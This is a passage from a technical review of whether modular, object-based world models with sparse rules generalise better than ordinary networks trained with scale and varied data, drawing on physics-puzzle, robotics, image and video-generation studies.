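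### Several mechanisms or one

The model by Nguyen and colleagues is the closest to the neural production system. Each slot chooses one of several mechanisms using a summary of all the slots. They compared it with three models of similar size on PHYRE, a set of physics puzzles in which the player places a ball so that a green object ends up touching a target. A model scores higher if it needs fewer attempts.

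| Model | Interaction | Update functions | Familiar puzzle types | New puzzle types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotFormer | Dense | One | 76.4 | 42.5 |
| SwitchFormer | Dense | Several | 78.3 | 48.4 |
| Neural production system | One contextual slot | Several | 80.5 | 42.6 |
| Nguyen and colleagues' model | Summary of all slots | Several | 82.9 | 57.4 |

SlotFormer is a transformer that operates on slots, and SwitchFormer is a transformer with several experts. Comparing them comes close to testing several rules with dense interaction, another control that was missing in 2021. The experts added 1.9 points on familiar puzzles and 5.9 on new ones, which is modest evidence that separate functions help more in unfamiliar situations. However, the experts are parts of a larger network rather than complete rules of motion.

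The neural production system beat SlotFormer by 4.1 points on familiar puzzles but by only 0.2 on new ones. Reading a single contextual slot therefore gave no clear benefit on new puzzles, where the theory predicts the most benefit. Nguyen and colleagues used their own implementation of the neural production system, and a better-tuned one might have done better.

Their own model led by 9 points on new puzzle types. It differs from SwitchFormer in its mechanisms, in how it summarises the other slots, and in updating slots one after another. None of the four models combines the same summary with a single large mechanism, so the table doesn't show how much the separate mechanisms contributed.

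Nguyen and colleagues also tried something close to the unseen pairing of colour and motion. In training, blue objects were always fixed floors, but in the test some were balls that could roll and fall like the red and green ones. The model predicted suitable movements, although it distorted the ball's shape. However, Nguyen and colleagues show only examples from this test and give no scores for their model or the others.

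In one PHYRE example, four of the five mechanisms appeared to handle collisions, sideways motion, rest and falling, and the fifth had no clear function. The roles were divided more cleanly than in the production system on bouncing balls, though this finding comes from inspecting a few steps.

*MoRE* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several experts with a single expert more directly. Its robot model predicts how the points on an object's surface will move. One expert handles pushing rigid objects, another pushing deformable objects, and a third grasping deformable objects. The router learns from labels that identify the right expert.

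| Version | Rigid, pushed | Deformable, pushed | Deformable, grasped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single expert | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| Three experts, labelled routing | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.026 |

The errors fell in all three cases. For rigid objects, part of the gain may come from a built-in law, because that expert can only rotate and shift the object as a whole. The two deformable experts have identical designs, so their gains are better evidence that separating the experts helps. Two versions with implicit routing gave mixed results, and one had an error of 0.045 on rigid objects, worse than the single expert. This agrees with the synthetic tasks, where separate modules helped most when the experimenter assigned them. The study has little bearing on sparse interaction because it concerns different types of motion.

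Another way to separate the rules is to write them as code. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes PoE-World, in which a language model writes many small programs that together form a world model. Each program can be revised without changing the others.

### Scenes without clear objects

Most of these models assume that a scene divides into objects, but a rope has no obvious parts, and a heap of a hundred grains has far more parts than a model with a few slots can represent. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DDP-WM*, call dividing such scenes into objects "ill-defined" and propose keeping sparsity without objects. Their model divides the image into patches, predicts which patches will change substantially, and runs its main predictor only on those. A step that needs much less computation then adjusts the remaining patches.

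The dense comparison was again DINO-WM, which processes every patch in full. Planning with the sparse model brought the rope closer to its target shape, with an error of 0.31 compared with 0.41 for DINO-WM. For the grains, the errors were 0.24 and 0.26 respectively. On Push-T, each planning decision took 16 seconds with the sparse model and 120 with DINO-WM. Sparse computation can therefore work well where slots are unsuitable, although Yin and colleagues tested it only in familiar conditions.

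The low-compute adjustment turned out to be essential. In one experiment on Push-T, Yin and colleagues left it out and copied the remaining patches exactly, as Thakkar and colleagues' model does with boxes. They also varied how the planner measures distance from the goal.

| Remaining patches | Planner compares all patches | Planner compares only patches that differ from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | 62% | 70% |
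| Cheaply adjusted | 90% | 98% |

With copying, the predicted images had 427 wrong pixels on average after five steps, fewer than the dense model's 524. The planning problem comes from the pretrained encoder, whose description of each patch depends partly on the rest of the image. When the block moves, the vectors for the background change slightly even if its pixels don't. Copying the old vectors made the planner's estimate of its distance from the goal change abruptly between slightly different actions, so it often settled on a poor plan. The positions of stationary boxes don't depend on the rest of the scene, so they can be copied safely. Here, too, whether a world changes sparsely depends on the variables used to describe it.

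The dense model succeeded in 90% of attempts, the same as the sparse model when the planner compared all patches. On this task, sparsity made planning faster but not more successful. The further gain to 98% came from the different measure of distance.

Another response is to relax the idea of an object. In *Latent Particle World Models*, Daniel, Qi and colleagues (2026) represent a scene as many "particles", each with a position, size, depth, transparency and appearance, plus one for the background. A transformer, rather than a set of separate rules, predicts how the particles move. The researchers acknowledge that earlier object-based models succeeded mostly in simulations or simple real scenes, and they train theirs on more complex real video. The objection that real scenes are untidy therefore applies more to models with a small, fixed set of slots than to all object-based models.

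### Which of the three claims the studies isolate

These studies isolate sparsity better than the other claims, but they test two kinds of it. The gate on the boxes tests application sparsity almost in isolation, and it clearly reduces errors when most objects are still. In the experiments with learned links, contextual sparsity makes predictions less sensitive to irrelevant objects and probably improves control, but it does little for accuracy on familiar scenes.

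Comparing one network for the whole table with one shared by all the boxes partly isolates the benefit of representing objects, but those models were given the boxes' true states. When a model starts from images, pretrained features account for much of the benefit that might otherwise be attributed to slots.

The evidence is weakest for separate rules. The clearest gain came from the robot model with three experts, but it relied on labels identifying the right expert, and the puzzle experiments also changed other parts of the design. The Libero experiment is the most relevant to systematic generalisation because it measured performance on new combinations with and without sparse links. Sparse links improved that performance, but by no more than they did on a single task.

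## What ordinary networks achieve with scale and varied data

Goyal and Bengio accept that a good inductive bias helps less as data becomes plentiful. Some researchers go further and argue that an ordinary network, without slots or separate rules, becomes systematic once its training data covers enough combinations. If so, the early failures on SCAN and similar tasks came from narrow training sets rather than a missing mechanism. The evidence for this is good on tests of recombination, but weaker for extrapolation and for brief events such as collisions.

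### A plain network trained on many tasks

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) makes the best experimental case for this view. It reuses the "teacher" from Schug and colleagues' theorem. The teacher solves each task by multiplying the weights of each module m by a strength zₘ and adding up the results for a few of its M modules.

The learner is a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, with no built-in modules. It receives an input and a description of the task and must produce the teacher's output.

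The researchers varied the number of modules, the number combined in each task, the share of tasks held back from training and the size of the network. Performance on held-back tasks improved as the family of tasks grew, even with 99% or more of it held back. One reason is that a larger family leaves more tasks for training. With 99.9% held back, a family of 1,000 tasks leaves one and a family of a million leaves 1,000. But the number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 also grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, so the networks were not just memorising a fixed fraction of them.

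Larger networks also did better, given enough data, even though they have more room to memorise the training tasks.

The form of the task description made little difference. With 16 modules combined three at a time, R² on held-back tasks was 1.00 whether the description listed the strengths directly or named the modules in a sentence. It was 0.97 when the network had to infer the task from only a few worked examples. This last case is the most relevant to video, where nobody labels the rules.

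In the earlier study by Schug and colleagues, two monolithic methods failed on held-out combinations of this kind, while modular networks succeeded. The newer result suggests that the monolithic methods failed at least partly because of scale, but it doesn't show that structure is useless. Redhardt and colleagues found that transformers scaled better than multilayer perceptrons, and they conclude that architecture still affects how much data a network needs.

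### What the training tasks have to cover

Scale worked only when every module appeared in training and shared modules linked all the tasks, the same conditions that Schug and colleagues had needed for their modular student. Redhardt and colleagues proved that any learner needs these links, because without them different teachers can give the same outputs on every training task but different outputs on the rest. In their experiments, violating either condition worsened performance on new combinations of modules. Making a few modules unusually rare also hurt performance, but making a few unusually common did not. To apply this to real data, a designer would have to know what the modules are, which is usually unknown.

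They also proved that a compact solution exists. A multilayer perceptron can approximate any such teacher to within an error ε using on the order of

1/√ε + M

neurons, when the other dimensions of the problem are fixed. Going from 16 to 32 modules doubles the second term. Meanwhile the number of ways to choose three modules rises from 560 to 4,960, and a network that memorised each combination would have to grow accordingly. So a monolithic network has no need of exponential size to be systematic on these tasks. The theorem leaves open whether gradient descent finds the compact solution. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that it tends to, because training often favours simple solutions, but they have no proof of this.

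In the networks that succeeded, a linear decoder, which only weights and adds the activations of a hidden layer, could recover the strengths zₘ of the task's parts on held-back tasks. Across networks trained on different amounts of data, the decoder's accuracy predicted performance on new combinations almost perfectly. Even when the input already listed the strengths, networks that failed on new combinations had lost this information by their deeper layers, so including the strengths in the input was not enough to make a network generalise.

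A similar but looser relationship held in four image generators asked to draw scenes such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt. How readable the parts were accounted for between 49% and 76% of the variation in success across types of prompt. This is a correlation, and prompts that are hard for other reasons might lower both readability and success.

The result weakens the case for building modules into a network, since an undivided network can learn to represent the parts internally without them. It does less to weaken the argument for reusable rules, because a network that separates the parts of a task and recombines them does much of what Goyal and Bengio wanted. The remaining dispute is whether a designer has to provide the separation. These tasks also contain no interacting objects, and the description always specifies the task, as the rule label did in Mittal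 and colleagues' experiments.

### More images or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the number of training images from the number of different combinations in them, which usually grow together. Their networks had to name two properties of a pictured object, such as a digit's identity and its colour. Each property has n possible values, which gives n² pairs, and each value appears in training with only k values of the other property.

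With n = 3 and k = 2, six of the nine pairs appear in training. Networks trained from scratch were nearly always right on those six, but their accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78% on the three unseen pairs. Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each network using the test results, which should have made the networks look better than they were.

They then set k to 1 and used four times as many images. Accuracy on unseen pairs still fell by 60% to 80%. This is a harsh test of volume, because if every 3 in training is red, a network can't learn from more red 3s whether the label "3" refers to the shape or the colour. The experiment shows that more images of old combinations can't replace missing ones, but it leaves open whether volume helps once the combinations are varied.

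Adding combinations did help, and the networks' internal descriptions changed as it did:

| Share of pairs in training | What the network's features were like | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 10% | Properties poorly separated | Near chance |
| About 25% to 75% | Each property readable, but the two not additive | 60% to 80% |
| Over about 75% | Nearly additive | Over 90% on most datasets |

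"Additive" means that the vector for a red 3 is close to a vector for red plus a vector for 3. Uselis and colleagues proved that if features are exactly additive and the vectors for the values are sufficiently independent, a linear classifier can get every unseen pair right after seeing each value with only two values of the other property. With ten values of each property, that is 20 of the 100 pairs. This is close to the result for the additive pictures, where 19 pictures determined all 100 because the designer had built addition into the decoder. Here an ordinary network learned the additive structure itself, but only after training on most of the pairs.

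These networks needed three-quarters of the combinations and Redhardt and colleagues' networks needed less than a hundredth, but the share is a poor measure of coverage. There are 906,192 ways to choose six modules from 32, and a random 1% of those sets would include each module about 1,700 times, alongside many different modules. With ten colours and ten digits, 75% of the pairs gives each colour only seven or eight digits. The tasks also differ, since a network that starts from images has to learn what the properties are.

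Very large collections of images don't remove the problem. Uselis and colleagues counted pairs of nouns and adjectives in LAION-400M, a web collection of 400 million captioned images, and found that most possible pairs never occur. Even some plausible pairs, such as "tiny seat", are rare or missing. They also tested CLIP, DINOv2 and other encoders pretrained on large collections, which did better than networks trained from scratch. Their accuracy on unseen pairs was over 90% for some properties but much lower for others. Classifiers built on these encoders still improved when trained on more varied pairs.

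### Training on tasks that require recombination

Variety can also come from changing the task itself. Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer on many small artificial languages. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so memorising that "dax" meant red did not help. The network had to work out the meanings from a few examples and then use them in new commands. This training directly rewards recombination, and it gives an ordinary architecture an inductive bias that other designers would have tried to build in.

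Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the resulting skill did not extend to output lengths outside the training range. Even so, the 2023 study undermines the inference from SCAN that a standard network needs a different architecture to learn to recombine words.

### Object-based encoders with limited data

If training on a wide range of combinations can replace built-in structure, then representing objects separately should help most when training covers few combinations. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, using questions about pictures of several objects. In one of their three sets of scenes, an object's shape, size and material can combine in 192 ways. They held back 20% of these combinations for testing and trained models on 80%, 40% or 20% of the total, always with 40,000 images.

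The dense encoder was DINOv2, which describes an image with 256 vectors, one per patch. The object-based encoder compressed the same features into seven slots. A transformer then answered the questions using one of the two descriptions. The table shows the percentage of questions about new combinations that it answered correctly.

| Transformer | Encoder | 80% in training | 40% in training | 20% in training |
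|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Dense | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Two layers | Slots | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| Five layers | Dense | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Five layers | Slots | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

Slots were better throughout with the small transformer, but with the larger one the dense encoder overtook them when the training data was diverse. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots help when variety, the number of images or computing power is limited, and that dense encoders catch up when all three are plentiful. The direction of the results supports this, but the effects were mostly small. On the other two sets of scenes, the slots' advantage never exceeded 1.6 percentage points with the small transformer or 0.4 with the larger one.

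The dense encoder also needed more computation to outperform the slots. On one set of scenes, it needed 1.5 times as much to match them and three times as much to score 3.5 points higher.

Compactness alone doesn't explain the slots' advantage. When the researchers compressed the dense description into seven vectors by other means, it generally did worse than the slots. However, only the slot encoder had an extra stage of training on images from each set of scenes, which may account for part of the difference.

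Variety mattered more than volume here too. About 16,000 images with the most varied objects usually gave results at least as good as 40,000 images with half the variety. Extra images also helped more when the objects were varied, which fits the idea that volume is useful once the training data contains the combinations.

Kapl and colleagues also trained a transformer on the true properties of every object, so it did not have to interpret images. It answered nearly all the questions about new combinations after the most varied training, but struggled to reach 80% after the least varied. Perfect information about the objects is therefore not enough for recombination. The study does not test sparse interaction or separate rules, because a dense transformer did the reasoning in every case.

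### Video models trained from scratch

The standard reference for video is *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained diffusion models, which produce a video by gradually removing noise, on simulated moving shapes. The models had no slots or rules, and the researchers trained them from scratch to know exactly what was in the training data.

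To test extrapolation, the researchers used balls with sizes and speeds outside the training range. They increased the number of videos from 30,000 to 3 million and the model size from 22 million to 310 million parameters. For a ball moving at constant speed, the largest model's velocity error was 0.012 inside the training range and 0.427 outside it. More data and larger models did not consistently improve results outside the range.

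The recombination test used scenes from PHYRE, a set of physics puzzles. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, giving 70 possible groups. Ten of these groups appeared only in testing. People judged whether each generated video broke the laws of physics.

| Groups in training | Implausible videos, familiar groups | Implausible videos, new groups |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
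| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

Each group had 100,000 videos, so adding groups increased both variety and volume. But the model trained on six groups already did well on those six, which suggests that it lacked variety rather than volume. Model size also helped, since a smaller model trained on all 60 groups produced implausible videos 24% of the time.

The first row is the most interesting for the argument about sparse rules, because Kang and colleagues chose the six groups so that every pair of object kinds appeared together in at least one of them. A model that had learned how each pair interacts would have had most of what it needed for the new groups, yet two-thirds of the tested model's videos were implausible. So an ordinary network did not extract pairwise rules from data that contained all the pairs. It came close to correct behaviour only after training on 60 of the 70 groups.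 The study did not include a network with sparse rules, so it is unknown whether one would have managed with six.

A simpler experiment used training videos of red balls and blue squares. When a test video began with a red square, the model turned it into a ball, and it made this kind of mistake in all 1,400 test cases. Kang and colleagues describe this as copying the nearest training example, with colour counting for more than shape. As in the experiment with one partner per value, colour and shape never varied separately in the training data.

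### Later video models

Video models of 2026 are pretrained on large, varied datasets, and on some tests this changes the result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, further trained six pretrained models on videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Every training video showed one object, with an effective pendulum length between 0.81 and 1.51 metres. The training objective rewarded only accurate video and contained no physical law.

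A longer pendulum swings more slowly, so the researchers could work out the pendulum length implied by each generated video. At test lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, the best model's typical error was at most 6.3%. The nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away, so the model was not copying the nearest example. When shown two or three objects of different lengths, three of the six models made each one swing at roughly its own rate.

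Two comparison models were trained only on the lamp videos. Their error on familiar cases was about half that of the best pretrained model. But only 14 to 18 of their 36 assumed lengths lay beyond the training range on the correct side, compared with all 36 for the pretrained model. When the scene contained three objects, the comparison models merged them into one in the centre, where the object had been in every training video.

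The broad pretraining evidently made the difference, which is good evidence for the rival explanation. It also makes it less certain that the model extrapolated. The lengths were outside the range of the lamp videos, but the pretraining collections may well contain swinging objects of every length. The hanging objects also did not affect one another. When Li, Wang and colleagues added a block that rocks and strikes the floor, the model reproduced only 31% of the drop in speed at each impact. Smooth motion was easier to learn than the contact that a collision rule is meant to handle.

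Other tests show that these abilities are uneven. *The Flip Test* (2026) uses pairs of almost identical opening images that should lead to different outcomes. In one pair, a ball should drop through a pipe in only one scene, but 7 of 11 models showed it dropping in both. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) asked three open video generators for particular physical values, such as the strength of gravity. Where the motion was clear enough to measure, two produced a wrong value that depended on the random seed and hardly at all on the request. On 40 physics tasks in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the best of eight models scored 57.76 out of 100. None of these tests controls the training data, so a model could fail because the data covered a case poorly or succeed because the data included that same case.

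Direct tests of recombination are rare. In *H3-World* (2026), a model of video games was trained on 83 of 135 possible combinations of character and camera controls. It followed both controls in a combination absent from training, but the paper shows only one illustrated example of this, without a score. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that robot video models improved with more data mainly when the data covered more kinds of contact, and that training on more varied objects improved predictions for unseen ones.

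### The order in which a model computes

Some failures that look like missing rules may have another cause. Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026), in *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, trained models on videos of five colliding balls. The errors of a standard diffusion model, which works on all the frames of a video together, grew with video length because longer videos contained longer chains of collisions, each depending on the one before. With a single ball, and so no collisions between balls, this growth largely disappeared.

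Generating the frames in order kept errors low and nearly constant. Adding layers also helped, more than widening them did, but using more than about 50 noise-removal steps did not. Diaz Chao and colleagues conclude that the standard model has too few steps that build on one another. A network that applies rules step by step already works in order, so some of its advantage over a model that predicts everything at once might come from the order rather than the rules.

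The order of generation also affects extrapolation. *ViDecide* (2026) trained video models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with up to three boxes and tested them with four and five. Another test used larger boards in a dot-connecting puzzle. Models that generated all frames together solved almost none of the larger puzzles. Models that generated one frame after another solved 32% to 51%, and 38% to 74% after further training. These frame-by-frame models are dense and have no explicit objects or rules, yet they handled more objects than they had trained on.

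### Expert routing in language models

Many large language models use a mixture of experts, which at first glance resembles a set of sparse rules. In certain layers, a router picks a few experts to process each token (a word or piece of a word). The router's choice corresponds to a rule's condition and the expert's computation to its action, and the same expert can be used in many different contexts. Designers use a mixture of experts mainly because it gives a model far more parameters without a matching increase in computation.

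An expert lacks binding. A collision rule has a separate input for each of the two balls, but an expert has only one input, the vector for a single token. In "the red ball hits the green ball", attention layers have already mixed information from the other words into the vector for "hits" when the expert receives it, and the expert has no separate input for either ball.

Routing does not make the interactions sparse either. Attention still determines which tokens affect one another, and in its standard form each token draws on all the earlier ones. Routing also does not provide application sparsity, because every such layer updates every token. It only limits how many parameters are in use. SCOFF is the most similar design from Bengio's group, because it picks one of several schemata for each object file and leaves interaction to attention. But an object file is meant to hold one object,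 whereas a token need not correspond to an object.

Recent analyses give little reason to treat experts as rules. Routing by category in *SpecDrop* did not help with text, and the learned router in the robot controllers combined the experts' skills badly. An expert can help with a recognisable type of input without carrying out one reusable operation. The success of mixture-of-experts language models is therefore evidence that selecting parameters is efficient, but only weak evidence for sparse rules about objects.

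### Frontier models

The most capable language models of late 2026 prove new mathematical theorems and complete long programming tasks. This requires combining familiar steps in ways that no training set could have listed in advance. It is strong evidence against the strong reading of Goyal and Bengio's claim, that scale cannot produce flexible reasoning without an architecture built around objects and rules. It is weaker evidence against what they actually wrote, which is that new inductive biases of some kind are needed. The companies that build these models don't publish their full designs or training data, so outsiders can't tell which combinations were new to a model. They also can't separate the effect of size from the effects of attention, expert routing, practice on problems with checkable answers, or writing out intermediate steps, some of which Goyal and Bengio might count as biases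 towards system 2 reasoning. A controlled test would train two models on the same data with the same computing power, one with sparse rules and one without, and compare them on combinations known to be absent from that data.
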